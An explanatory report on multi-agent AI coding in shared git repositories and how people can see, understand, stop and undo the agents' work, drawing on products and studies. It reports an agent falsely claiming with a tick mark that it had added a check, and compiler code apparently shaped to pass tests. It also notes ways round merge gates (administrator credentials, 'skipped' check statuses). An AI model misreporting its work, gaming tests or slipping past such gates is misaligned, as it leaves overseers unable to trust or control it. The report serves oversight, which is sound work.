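# AI agents working together through shared code repositories, and how to oversee them

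## How agents work together through a repository

A coding agent is a program built on a large language model that does software work over many steps. It opens files, edits them, runs commands, reads the output and picks its next action. Until about the autumn of 2025, as Osmani recalls in *The Code Agent Orchestra* (2026), most developers worked with one such assistant at a time and waited for each answer. Some now run several at once on the same code. These agents coordinate mostly through a repository, the store of files and past changes that programmers have long used to avoid interfering with each other's work, so the repository is the first place for a supervisor to look.

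A supervisor of agents in a repository must be able to see what they did, understand it, stop an agent before its next action takes effect, and undo what it has already done. Seeing what the agents did requires a record and access to it. Understanding it requires a legible record, one from which a person who was not present can work out what was done, by which agent and for what stated reason. A supervisor can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, anyone can see a change of 4,000 lines, but almost nobody will understand it in an afternoon. A change that an agent merges a minute after proposing it may be easy to undo, but a person with other work to do has no chance of stopping it.

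### Git and the hosting platform

Git is a free program that tracks changes to a set of files. Each recorded set of changes is called a commit and carries a time, a message and an author's name. Git takes that name from the settings of whoever made the commit, so the name alone doesn't prove who that was. A branch is a separate line of commits. In the usual routine, as described by GitHub, the hosting platform on which most of the products below run, a contributor creates a branch from the main copy, edits files there without affecting others, and then has git merge the changes back. If two branches change the same lines, git reports a conflict that somebody has to settle, but it gives no warning when changes to different lines don't work together.

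Hosting platforms add discussion pages and automation. An issue is a numbered page that describes a bug or task and collects comments. A pull request is a proposal to merge a branch. Its page shows the changed lines, and others can comment on them, ask for corrections or approve the proposal. Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change. A full copy of the repository includes the commits but not the issues, comments and reviews, which are stored on the platform's servers.

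A merge gate is a condition that the platform enforces before a change enters the main branch. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* names two common ones, an approving review from another collaborator and a pass from every required check, and the merge button stays disabled until both are met. Repositories rely heavily on gates to block changes, but the gates have gaps. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, the rules do not apply to administrators by default, so an agent running with an administrator's credentials can bypass them. A required check also lets a change through if its status is "skipped" or "neutral", so passing the gate does not prove that a test ran. Any person or program with write access can set a check's status, unless the project has specified a single app whose result it will accept.

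To reverse a merged change, a person normally adds a new commit that restores the old lines, so the history shows both the change and its reversal. A force push can make work harder to undo because it replaces a branch's history on the platform and can drop commits that others relied on. GitHub blocks force pushes on protected branches by default, but an agent's own working branch usually has no such protection.

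### One bug fix, three agents

In one invented example, a public library uses a small program to calculate fines for overdue books. A librarian opens issue 212 to report that the program charges readers for days when the library was closed. One agent writes code for the program's repository, another reviews it and a third merges it.

The writing agent comments on the issue that it is taking the task. It makes a branch and reads the code for fines. Its first fix breaks the reminder letters, so it discards that and writes another that skips Sundays and public holidays. It commits this and opens a pull request that cites the issue. The tests pass. The reviewing agent comments that Easter Monday moves from year to year and that the fix contains only this year's date. The writing agent adds a second commit that calculates the date, the tests pass again, and the reviewing agent approves. The merging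 agent checks that the tests have passed and the change has been approved, then merges it. No person has read the code. The platform closes the issue and e-mails the librarian, eleven minutes after the writing agent took the task.

| Step | What the repository or the platform keeps | What leaves no record there |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the issue | Text, account, time | The conversation at the desk that led to it |
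| Claiming the task | A comment from the writing agent's account | The operator's instructions to the agent; the issues it passed over |
| Writing the fix | Two commits: changed lines, declared author, time, message | Files read, commands run, the discarded fix and the reason it failed |
| Testing | A result for each check and, for a limited time, a log | Cases that no test covers |
| Reviewing | The comment on Easter Monday; the approval | Which files the reviewing agent opened; whether it ran the code |
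| Merging | The merge, the account that made it, the time | Whether any person looked |

The lack of a record of the discarded fix is a loss, since the next agent to work on this code may well try the same fix again. The last row matters more for oversight, because a person who reads every line and closes the page without commenting leaves the same record as a person who never opened it.

Products on sale already fill these roles. In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched a suite of agents called Claude Ship. One agent reviews pull requests, another repairs failing tests and answers review comments, and a third approves changes under a policy that the team keeps in a file. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports that, according to the documentation, a change can go from pull request to merged code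 with no person touching it if the policy permits and the team has switched on GitHub's auto-merge. Auto-merge then does the job of the library's merging agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced in September that GitHub's own reviewing agent can also give approvals where administrators allow it.

Anthropic's *AI in the PR review loop*, a lesson on the company's training site, lists findings, fixes, ratings and approvals as part of the pull request's history, and concludes that "the PR is the audit record" of such a loop. That is fair for those items, but the history leaves out what is in the right-hand column of the table. Some set-ups deliberately add to that column to save the person's time. In Squad, an open-source project that installs a small team of agents in a repository, a testing agent can reject a draft, and a different agent then has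 to repair it. GitHub's *How Squad runs coordinated AI agents inside your repository* explains that, where a team has automated this reviewing, the person gets the pull request that survives the loop and does not review every attempt.

Operators can keep the missing part outside the repository. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that writes each event of an agent's run to an append-only log, which the system can add to but not change. The log is stored outside the machine the agent works on, so it survives a crash, and it would include the discarded fix. But the log belongs to whoever runs the agent, and readers of the repository don't get it.

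The library's results on the four tests are mixed. The librarian can see the change, and with a little help she could understand it, because the commits are small and the comment on Easter Monday gives a reason. She had no practical chance of stopping it, because she first heard about it in the closing e-mail. A programmer can reverse the code with one commit, but if the fix was wrong and the program sent out bills overnight, somebody also has to write to the readers. Claude Ship's repairing agent makes some of this easier. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that after each push the agent posts a comment on what it changed and how to undo it, and that a developer can halt it by writing "@claude stop". The comment is the agent's own description of its work, so a careful supervisor would compare it with the changed lines.

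### Messages, notes and memory

The comment on Easter Monday was a direct message from one agent to whoever was responsible for the change. Agents usually send direct messages as issue comments or reviews. They also communicate indirectly through what they leave in the shared files, such as task lists, notes, commit messages and the code itself. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same distinction between explicit and implicit communication. Its example of implicit communication is a developer who infers a colleague's aims from past commits and avoids interfering with them.

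Some systems rely almost entirely on indirect signals. Geng and Neubig (2026), in *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents*, built one in which a manager agent assigns tasks in a fixed format and each working agent makes a commit to report that it has finished. Geng and Neubig chose this over free conversation because earlier work had found that misunderstandings between agents were a leading cause of failure.

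Agents can also misread indirect messages, as an experiment by Mediratta and colleagues shows. Two agents took turns on the same files, each with its own request, and could see either the history of earlier edits or only the current files. Agents overwrote the other's work in 30% of hand-overs when they could see the history, and in 15% when they could not. The transcripts suggest that agents who saw edits under another's name compared them with their own request, found that they did not fit, and replaced them as failed attempts. Without the history, agents sometimes took the same lines for existing behaviour and built on them. The agents with the history saw the edits but did not understand that somebody else wanted them, which a list of changes does not necessarily show.

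Agents depend on such traces more than people do because they forget. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long project does not fit. Developers therefore run agents in sessions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long running AI agent problem* quotes Anthropic as saying that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". A programmer who comes back on Monday remembers that the first fix broke the reminder letters, but the writing agent can find this out in a new session only if an earlier session recorded it where the new one will look.

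Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes a simple version of the remedy. Each of his sixteen agents started in a fresh working environment and was told to keep progress notes up to date for its successors. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git forced the second to choose another. The agents had no other way to communicate. Osmani lists four places where memory survives a reset: the commit history, a progress log, a file of tasks and their states, and AGENTS.md, a file of standing advice that agents read when they start. Squad keeps a file of shared decisions and, for each agent, a description of its role and a history of its work.

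This mostly helps a supervisor. The memory is plain text that she can read and correct, and git records who changed it and when. Squad's decisions file holds only the decisions that an agent wrote into it, so GitHub overstates its completeness by calling it "a perfect audit trail of every decision the team has made".

Whoever writes to shared memory can also influence later sessions. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, explains that by convention the software around the model loads guidance files into the context window automatically, and that agents may update these files themselves. A new line in such a file therefore affects every agent that starts afterwards, and it deserves at least as much scrutiny as a change to the program. Osmani cites research from ETH Zurich in which guidance files written by developers raised agents' success rates by about 4%, while files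 written by language models lowered them by about 3% and made the runs over 20% more expensive. These effects are small, but Osmani still draws from them a firm rule that a person should approve every line.

Some messages never reach the repository. In the agent teams that Osmani demonstrates, the agent building the server tells the agent building the web page what form the data will arrive in, without going through the lead agent. Slack sells channels where people and agents discuss a change together. Review comments there can sync with GitHub, or a reviewer can send them straight to the channel for the agent to act on. Someone who later reads only the commits will find the resulting code but may have to guess what was requested.

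### Older bots that follow rules

Automatic contributors existed before language models. Dependabot, GitHub's own bot, checks the outside packages a project depends on and opens a pull request when a newer version appears. It follows fixed rules, so a maintainer (a person who runs the project) can tell from its configuration what sort of change it will propose, usually a new version number in one or two files. She can turn the bot off with one edit and restore the old version number with another. Dependabot does well on all four tests, with one reservation about understanding. A new version number can bring in thousands of lines of somebody else's code, which the bot has not examined and the reviewer rarely reads.

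GitHub Agentic Workflows, a tool that GitHub made generally available on 28 October 2026, lets maintainers describe what they want in plain English instead of writing a script. A coding agent then carries out the instructions, for instance by sorting new issues or writing tests, as Rojas explains in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (2026). An instruction such as "close issues that are clearly duplicates" leaves the agent to judge what is clear, and it may judge differently from one run to the next. Because a supervisor can't tell from the instruction what the agent will do, she has to rely more on limits to what it can do. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the tool starts agents with read-only access and leaves writing to separate jobs with their own permissions, but that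 these protections do not cover a workflow whose owner grants it direct write permission.

Older bots are still in use, and agents now process their output. *GitHub Copilot app for Beginners* (Harrison, 2026) shows newcomers how to have an agent triage the pull requests that Dependabot opens. Dependabot still follows a rule when it opens them, but what happens to them next may not be rule-based.

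### Whose agents they are

How much anyone can oversee depends heavily on who owns the agents and who owns the repository.

In the simplest arrangement, one person or company owns both the agents and the repository. The owner wrote the instructions, holds the credentials and can keep the session logs, so in principle she can see everything, including what is in the right-hand column of the table above. She can stop every agent by shutting down the machines they run on, and she can return the main branch to any earlier state. She loses her understanding of the code before she loses this access or control. Carlini's agents went through nearly 2,000 sessions, and he says the thought of programmers deploying software they have never personally verified makes him uneasy. Adding a manager agent does not necessarily solve this problem. The one that Geng and Neubig built merges finished work and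 tracks progress, but it does not review the code in detail at every step.

In a company with many developers, several people's agents share one repository. Each developer sees her own agent's instructions and log, but only the commits and pull requests from her colleagues' agents. She can halt her own agent at any time, but she needs a merge gate, an administrator or the colleague to stop a colleague's agent. Reversing a change is also harder, because other people's agents may have already built on it.

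The most awkward feature of this arrangement is that two requests may conflict without anyone having read both. In an example from Mediratta and colleagues, one developer asks for a list to ignore capital letters when sorting, another asks for it to be sorted in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. The researchers ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 test cases, made up of such conflicting pairs and of pairs that had to share an interface. On the conflicting pairs, a single agent given both requests satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working at once, each unaware of the other, did so 16% of the time, and at most 32% when they could exchange messages. The researchers picked pairs whose separate solutions would clash, so the figures show how often agents fail when requests clash, not how often clashes arise in ordinary work. In 58% of the failures on conflicting pairs, across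 the various ways of running agents in parallel, each agent's half passed its own tests, so two developers who checked only their own agent's work would both have reported success. Git flagged a conflict in nearly all of those cases, but only at the merge, after both agents had finished.

In a third arrangement, found in public projects, the agents belong to strangers. Anyone with an account, or their agent, can usually comment on an issue or propose a change. The maintainers see an account name, some text and some code. They do not see an agent's instructions or log, and they often cannot tell whether a person is behind the account, because an agent that leaves no marker looks like any other contributor. *Agentic Much?* also had to identify agents from outside, by looking for guidance files and for explicit markers in commits and pull requests.

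Maintainers can close a pull request from a stranger's agent or block its account, which keeps the agent out of their project but does not switch it off, so it may continue in other projects. The agent's operator could switch it off if he is watching, but he has no say over the project. A maintainer can revert code she has merged, but she cannot recall copies users have already installed. When two strangers' agents reply to each other under an issue, the maintainers can read the whole exchange but cannot control either agent. Each operator controls only his own agent and knows only the instructions he gave it.

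## Dividing the work and combining the results

Agents that belong to strangers follow no common plan. An operator who runs all the agents herself can give them one, and the usual plan has seven steps:

1. Split the job into tasks that agents can finish separately.
2. Give each agent its own copy of the files, so that one agent's half-finished edits don't break another's tests.
3. Have each agent claim a task before it starts. A task claim is a record that tells the other agents who is working on what.
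4. Let the agent do the work and test it in its own copy.
5. Merge the change with whatever the other agents have finished in the meantime, and settle any conflicts.
6. Test the combined code before the main branch takes it.
7. Mark the task as finished, then release the claim.

A bad split can make a team of agents worse than a single agent. Geng and Neubig built a manager agent that first maps the dependencies between parts of a program. It assigns a task only after everything the task depends on has merged, and it gives files that depend on each other to the same agent. But it can still choose badly. In one run on the Python library minitorch, it assigned a file critical for passing the tests, and the team passed 34.3% of them. In another run it never assigned that file, and the team passed 8.7%, compared with 17.4% for a single agent. A person can read a task list in a few minutes, so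 it takes little effort to step in before the agents start.

For the second step, git has a feature called a worktree, which gives each agent a separate folder and branch. Geng and Neubig compared this with having agents share one folder and telling them to stay out of each other's files. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two benchmarks, one about writing Python libraries and the other about reproducing the code behind research papers. On the libraries, a single agent scored 53.1%, a team in a shared folder 56.1% and a team with separate worktrees 59.1%. On the papers, the team in a shared folder scored 55.5%, below the single agent's 57.2%, while the team with separate worktrees scored 63.3%. The papers didn't come with a file structure, so it was harder for the manager to decide in advance which files each agent should work on.

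### A compiler written by sixteen agents

Carlini's compiler project, which he described in February 2026, followed most of these steps without a manager. He asked sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. They had to write it from scratch, without internet access, and it had to be able to compile the core of the Linux operating system. Each agent worked in a container, a sealed-off environment with its own copy of the repository. When an agent finished a session, a short script started the next one.

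The agents claimed tasks by putting small text files in a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the slower one's claim because it came from an out-of-date copy of the repository. That agent then had to update its copy, where it saw that the task was taken. After finishing a task, an agent merged the others' changes into its own copy, sent the result to the common repository and deleted its claim. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them without help.

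No agent directed the others, and each usually picked whatever problem seemed most obvious to do next. A few had standing jobs. One removed duplicate code, another made the compiler faster, and others worked on the efficiency of the code it produced, the overall design and the documentation.

This worked well as long as there were many separate things to fix. At first each agent took a different failing test. When 99% of the tests passed, each agent took a different open-source program and tried to get it to compile. Then the agents tried to compile Linux and got stuck, because each one ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. The claim files didn't help, because there was in effect only one task to claim.

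Carlini got the agents making progress again by using GCC, an established C compiler he trusted to compile Linux correctly. He wrote a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the resulting system failed, the fault was somewhere in that selection, and an agent could narrow it down by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. This let the agents fix different bugs in different files. Some pairs of files still failed together even though each file worked on its own, and finding them took another kind of test.

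The finished compiler has about 100,000 lines. It took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and just under $20,000 in charges for the model. It can build a working Linux for three families of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. But it isn't a replacement for GCC:

- It can't produce compact enough code for the first stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. The limit is 32 kilobytes and its output is over 60, so it calls GCC for that stage.
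- Its own assembler and linker, the programs that do the last steps of building, are still somewhat buggy.
- It fails on some projects.
- With every optimisation switched on, its output runs less efficiently than GCC's output with every optimisation off.

Near the end of the project, the agents often broke old features when they added new ones. Carlini only then set up continuous integration to block such commits. He tried hard to fix several of the remaining defects but couldn't, partly because new features and bug fixes still often broke existing features. Anyone who copies his method should probably set up continuous integration on the first day.

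Chris Lattner, who created the compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes his verdict that it resembles "a competent textbook implementation". Lattner suspected that several design choices were made to pass tests rather than to solve the general problem. This is a natural result of having the agents work largely from the tests, since a weakness that no test exposed could easily stay in the code.

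### Why a claim is not enough

A claim stops two agents from doing the same task at the same time, but it doesn't stop one from doing the task again later. Suppose an agent claims issue 212 in the library's program, fixes it and deletes the claim. A second agent, working from a list that still shows the issue as open, finds no claim and fixes it again. To prevent this, the first agent has to record that the task is finished, and the second has to read that record before it starts. In the compiler project, the tests partly served as this record, since agents had no reason to work on a test that already passed.

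In *Before the Pull Request*, Sarkar (2026) presents grite, an open-source tool he built that stores task records inside git but apart from the project's files. The records travel with the code, so no central server is needed. An agent can claim a task for a set time, after which the claim expires. Grite records every action in an append-only log, which is also useful as evidence of who did what.

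In Sarkar's experiment, up to 32 agents chose tasks from a common pool. In one arrangement they chose freely, in another they had to claim a task first, and in a third they made claims and also consulted a shared record of finished tasks. Sarkar compared the arrangements at several team sizes, then did a separate run with heavy competition for tasks to see what kinds of failure would appear in the log.

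| Measure | No coordination | Claims only | Claims and shared record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main run, 32 agents: share of completed work that repeated a finished task | 78% | 64% | 0% |
| Main run, 32 agents: distinct tasks finished per round | 2.33 | 3.84 | 8.00 |
| Main run, 32 agents: conflicting edits | 410 | 138 | 48 |
| Second run: conflicting edits | 104 | 192 | 12 |
| Second run: finished tasks done again | 36 | 180 | 0 |
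| Second run: cases of an agent being refused claims repeatedly | 0 | 128 | 12 |

In the main run, claims helped somewhat and the shared record helped much more. In the second run, however, claims alone raised the number of conflicting edits from 104 to 192. An edit was conflicting if one agent overwrote what another had written in a task's record. An agent that redoes a finished task closes it a second time, which probably adds to the count. Sarkar warns against comparing absolute numbers between the two runs. Still, the results differ on whether claims alone are better than nothing, so it would be unwise to rely on even the modest gain in the main run.

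The agents in this experiment were simple programs that followed a fixed loop without a language model, and their tasks were abstract units with no code in them. The agents always respected each other's claims, which real agents may not do and grite can't enforce. Sarkar was also testing his own tool. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how much a real team would save. But these limitations don't affect the reason claims alone fail, which follows from what a claim records.

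How an operator stores claims also matters. If every task is a line in one shared file, two agents that update it at once can erase each other's entries. In Sarkar's example, two agents each add a different label to the same task. A tracker that keeps only the last version to arrive loses one label, while grite keeps both. Keeping each task in its own small file, as in the compiler project, avoids most of this trouble. Claims should also expire. One of the compiler agents accidentally shut down the script that kept restarting it, and an agent that stops like that in the middle of a task can leave behind a claim that blocks the others.

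Teams can keep the shared record in ordinary documents in the repository, as OpenAI does with some of its own projects. Whatever form the record takes, a supervisor can check it for warning signs. A claimed task with no commits after several hours suggests a crashed or stuck agent. Two branches that fix the same bug suggest that agents aren't reading the record.

### Changes that merge but do not work together

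Claims and records keep agents off the same task, but they do less to prevent conflicts between different tasks that depend on each other. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of conflict between changes. In a textual conflict, which git reports, both changes edit the same lines, or one deletes a file that the other edits. In a build conflict, the text merges but the program no longer compiles. In a semantic conflict, the program compiles but behaves wrongly because each change relies on something the other has altered. This report uses "semantic conflict" for both build and semantic conflicts, since git detects neither.

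The library's program gives a simple case. It has a function, `fine(days)`, that returns the amount a reader owes in pounds. Agent A wants to avoid rounding errors, so it changes the function to return pence and corrects every place in the program that uses it. Meanwhile agent B, working from the old copy, adds a reminder letter:

```python
# Agent A's version, now in pence
def fine(days):
    return days * 20

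# Agent B's new caller, which still expects pounds
def letter(days):
    return f"You owe £{fine(days):.2f}"
```

The two edits are in different files, so git merges them without complaint. A reader whose book is three days late now gets a letter asking for £60.00 instead of £0.60. Each agent has written a test for its own change, and both tests passed on the agent's own branch:

| Where the tests run | A's test: `fine(3)` gives 60 | B's test: `letter(3)` asks for £0.60 |
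|---|---|---|
| Agent A's branch | Passes | Does not exist yet |
| Agent B's branch | Does not exist yet | Passes |
| Both changes merged | Passes | Fails, because the letter asks for £60.00 |

B's test catches the error only when it runs on the merged code. If CI tested both pull requests in the morning and A's change was merged at noon, B's passing result doesn't show that B's change works with A's. The project has to bring B's branch up to date and run the tests again before merging it. GitHub can enforce this, either by refusing to merge branches that are out of date or by putting changes in a queue and testing each one on top of those ahead of it.

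B's test also has to call the real function. Programmers often replace a function with a stand-in during testing, to keep tests fast and isolated. If B's test used a stand-in that always returned 0.60, it would pass on the merged code too, and the wrong letters would go out. If agent A had added a required argument to the function instead of changing its unit, the program would have failed to build in a language that checks types before running. In Python, it would have failed only when somebody produced a letter.

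Semantic conflicts can occur even when neither agent calls a function the other changed. In an example from *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026), one agent speeds up a shop's price look-up by keeping recent prices in memory, and makes the existing update function clear the stored price. Another agent adds a bulk update that writes new prices straight to the database. After the merge, customers can see an old price even though the new one is in the database. Neither agent could have found the problem by checking its own work, because the rule that every update must clear the stored price existed only on the first agent's branch, and the bulk update existed only on the second's.

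Xia and colleagues also tested how often this happens to agents. They took twelve small functions from Django, a popular Python framework for websites, and wrote scripted changes that renamed them, added a required argument or changed what they returned. A coding agent running GPT-5.5, which couldn't see the change, then wrote new code that used the same functions. The two pieces merged cleanly but failed together in 105 of 108 runs, or 97%. The researchers designed the tasks so that an agent with old information would fail, so this result is roughly what one would expect.

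They got a very different result from real history. They found 417 pairs of related pull requests that people had already reviewed and merged into Django, and had agents redo each pair separately. Only one of 834 runs showed a failure caused by combining the changes. Xia and colleagues think that review had probably removed the clashes before those pull requests were merged. Their way of counting may also have lowered the figure, because they count a test only if it passes with each change alone. Read literally, this rule leaves out tests of new features, such as B's letter test, which can't pass on A's branch because there is no letter there. Neither figure is an estimate of how often semantic conflicts arise when agents work in parallel today. Xia and colleagues say that finding out would require records of such work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

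### Whether communication helps

If agent A had told agent B about the switch to pence, B could have written the letter correctly. Several groups have tested whether agents that can message each other avoid such problems.

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) contains 652 tasks based on twelve open-source libraries. In each task, two agents are each given a different feature to add to the same program. The features affect overlapping code but are compatible, which the researchers checked by writing a solution that contains both. Each agent works in its own container and can message the other at any time. At the end, a script merges the two results and runs the tests for both features. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in about 25% of cases, roughly half as often as a single agent that added both features.

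Messages between the agents made no significant difference to the success rate, even though the agents spent up to 20% of their steps on them. The messages did reduce textual conflicts, which occurred in 29.4% of runs when an agent's first message contained a plan and in 51.5% when it didn't. The agents were quite good at agreeing on who would edit which lines but much worse at agreeing on what those lines should do. In one case, two agents divided the line numbers correctly but never discussed which parameter values their code would use, and the result failed.

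Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs to find the cause. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly explained its work and the other carried on as if that work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. One agent reported, with a tick mark, that it had added a check to the code, but the check was missing after the merge. The other agent couldn't verify the report because it couldn't see its partner's copy of the code. In the remaining 26%, the agents' communication broke down, for example when one didn't answer the other's direct questions.

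Those models date from 2025, but Mediratta and colleagues found that the newer Claude Opus 4.8 still had trouble, and not only with conflicting requests. Some pairs of requests had to share an interface, for instance where one agent's code calls a function that the other is writing. A single agent given both requests satisfied both in 86% of these cases, while two agents with no information about each other did so in 57%. When the two could exchange messages, they reached 77% at best. In 53% of the failures on these pairs, the code merged cleanly but broke because the two halves didn't match in a name, the form of a call or the shape of some data. The same gap between one agent and two appeared with three other models, each run in two different coding products.

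The newer agents mostly discussed the right things. They reached a concrete agreement in 59% of the conversations about conflicting requests and 74% of those about shared interfaces. But they never read about a third of their messages, and they read only 21% to 23% before making their first edit, because they mainly checked for messages at the start and end of their work. Some agents followed the agreed design and still clashed over variable names or the order of imports. In other runs, each agent left the merging to the other, so neither did it.

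Communication did better when it gave an agent a specific fact in time:

- When Xia and colleagues gave the agent a short, accurate description of the other change before it started, 82% of the runs on Django functions succeeded. A script wrote those descriptions from finished changes, and agents in the middle of their work may not describe it so well.
- Mediratta and colleagues gave each agent the other's full request and told them to solve both together. On conflicting pairs, runs in which the agents named an owner for the disputed code passed 61% of the time, against 29% for the rest. In 15% of the conversations one agent simply did everything and the other withdrew.
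- *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a shared workspace in which agents claim whole files, announce what they intend to do and post their current status. It reports no semantic conflicts in its main set of tests, and credits the announcements and claims for the improvement over plain parallel work.

An operator can use these results without waiting for better models. She can have the software that runs the agents show each agent its new messages before its first edit and again before it merges, instead of relying on the agent to check for them. She can require any message about a shared function to include its exact form so that the recipient can test against it. A message claiming that work is finished should name a commit that others can open.

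### Taking turns, or planning ahead

The agents in these tests worked at the same time. Letting one finish before the other starts removes much of the problem. When Mediratta and colleagues had the second agent start from the first one's finished files, success on conflicting pairs rose from 16% to 54%, at almost the same cost as parallel work. On shared interfaces, success rose from 57% to 77%. This second gain could be chance with Claude Opus 4.8 alone, but it also appeared in all six other combinations of model and product. Giving both agents a second turn cost much more and didn't help. Taking turns is probably the best choice for two tasks that clearly touch the same code, but it takes longer, and a company with hundreds of developers can't make every agent wait for all the others.

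A manager can keep some of the speed by running only independent tasks in parallel. Geng and Neubig aimed to do this, and their teams beat single agents with all three models they tried. They report the largest gains with MiniMax 2.5, the weakest of the three when working alone: 25.6 percentage points on research papers and 14.7 on Python libraries. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gain was about six points on each benchmark.

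The teams also weren't faster. On the libraries, a single Claude agent took about 690 seconds on average, while a manager with four other agents took about 1,580 and cost more than four times as much. The agents work in parallel, but their changes have to be merged and tested one after another. The extra spending did bring a benefit, since letting a single agent run for longer didn't produce the same gain. An operator with a strong model and a moderate task may still prefer one agent.

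Differences in the tasks explain most of why two agents do worse than one in CooperBench while five do better than one in Geng and Neubig's study. Khatua and colleagues deliberately chose features that overlap, and neither agent was in charge. Geng and Neubig used large jobs with many separable parts and a manager that could see the whole job. When the manager also checked every agent's code before merging, the pass rate on eight of the libraries was 60.2%, compared with 55.1% when the agents checked their own, but the manager's checks made the runs about 64% longer.

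Some systems let agents choose what to do and warn them when they are about to collide. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) compares warnings with a planner that schedules the work in advance. Agents succeeded in one of nine scripted scenarios without coordination, four with warnings and all nine with a planner. Merge conflicts fell from 13 without coordination to 12 with warnings and none with a planner. Warnings worked when one task followed another, but when agents worked at the same time, the warning always came after the edit. Because the scenarios were scripted, they show how the timing works but not how well a planner would predict clashes in a real project.

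In *ATM*, Huang (2026) proposes that each agent declare what it intends to change before it writes anything, and that a program with fixed rules compare the declarations. The program can let two edits go ahead, combine them, make one wait, or block an edit when it can't determine whether they overlap. Because it compares regions within a file, two agents can work on different parts of the same file. The system covers only agents that share a workspace, not agents with separate copies, and Huang claims only that the method is feasible. The declarations would still be useful to a supervisor because they are among the few records that exist before an edit, when she can still stop it.

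### How conflicts grow with the number of agents

Each agent added to a project can conflict with every agent already there. Sixteen agents form 16 × 15 / 2 = 120 pairs. Suppose, for illustration, that each pair has a 1% chance of a conflict and that the pairs are independent. The chance of no conflicts is then 0.99^120, or about 30%, which leaves about a 70% chance of at least one. With eight agents, the chance of at least one conflict is about 25%, and with 32 it is over 99%.

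The true rate for uncoordinated agents is probably much higher than 1%. Xu and colleagues looked for agпents' pull requests that were open at the same time in the same public repository, and used git to merge one pair from each repository. Textual conflicts appeared in 19.8% of pairs from the same product, such as OpenAI's Codex, and in 41.7% of pairs from different products. At 19.8% per pair, four agents would have about a 73% chance of a conflict. *AgenticFlict* (2026), a larger study, instead measured how often an agent's pull request conflicts with the branch it is supposed to join, and found textual conflicts in 27.67% of more than 107,000 pull requests.

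These figures come from public projects where often nobody had divided the work, and where a pull request can stay open for a long time while the surrounding code changes. A team that divides the work in advance should have fewer conflicts. In the pairs that Xu and colleagues merged, about 27% of the conflicts arose because one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted, and 15% because both had created the same new file with different contents, which also suggests a lack of planning. None of these figures include semantic conflicts.

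The pairs aren't independent either, because conflicts tend to occur in a few heavily edited files. If sixteen agents all rewrite one file, the first merges cleanly and each of the other fifteen conflicts. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* found one fewer conflict than the number of agents at every team size from two to 32 in its scripted tests.

Real teams have also got worse as they grew. On the Python libraries, Geng and Neubig got better results with four working agents than with two, but worse results with eight. In a small test on 46 tasks, Khatua and colleagues saw success fall from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Part of that fall may reflect a bigger job, if each extra agent brought an extra feature that also had to work. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a much larger team at Cursor, a company that makes a code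 editor, where hundreds of agents (200 would form 19,900 pairs) worked on one project and wrote over a million lines of code.

Dividing the code well is the main way to reduce conflicts between agents. If sixteen agents work in four groups of four, and no group touches anything that another group uses, only 24 pairs can still conflict. At the assumed 1% per pair, the chance of at least one conflict falls from 70% to about 21%. An operator who isn't sure how far her project can be divided could start with two or three agents and add more while watching the repository's history. She probably has too many agents if they spend much of their time settling conflicts, or if the same lines keep changing back and forth between two versions.

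## Limiting what agents may do and whose instructions they follow

A task list can't stop an agent from misreading its task or following instructions that a stranger has left in an issue. How much harm follows depends mostly on what the agent's account is permitted to do. GitHub advises companies to plan limits on these permissions before they let staff start agents. That is the right order, because it is easier to withhold a credential than to make sure it has been cancelled.

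### A separate account for each agent

A credential is what a program presents to prove its identity, such as a password or a token (a long string of characters that works like a password). An agent on a developer's own computer normally uses the developer's credentials, so it can do nearly anything she can do, and the repository records its actions under her name. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* warns that such agents run without isolation, can use the network, and can read almost all the environment variables in her session. These variables are settings that programs read when they start, and they often include keys.

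With a separate account for the agent, the operator can give it fewer rights than she has and switch it off without locking herself out. GitLab, another hosting platform, combines the agent's identity with that of the person who started it. *Composite identity* explains that an agent on GitLab's servers acts through a service account, which is an account for a program, and gets either that account's role or the person's, whichever is more restrictive. A Maintainer has more rights than a Developer, so an agent with a Developer account has only Developer rights even when a Maintainer starts it.

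The arrangement has two weaknesses. An agent can reach every project that its account belongs to and its user can access, even if the user has never used the agent there. No person starts a scheduled agent, so only its account's role limits what it can do. Operators should therefore add the account to as few projects as possible and give scheduled agents a role with fewer permissions than other agents have.

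GitLab's *Composite Identity* notes that the actions of agents that share an account are harder to tell apart, and it recommends tightly scoped accounts for agents that customers set up themselves. GitLab also says that the accounts of its ready-made agents may remain members of projects after an administrator turns the agents off, so the administrator should check the member list.

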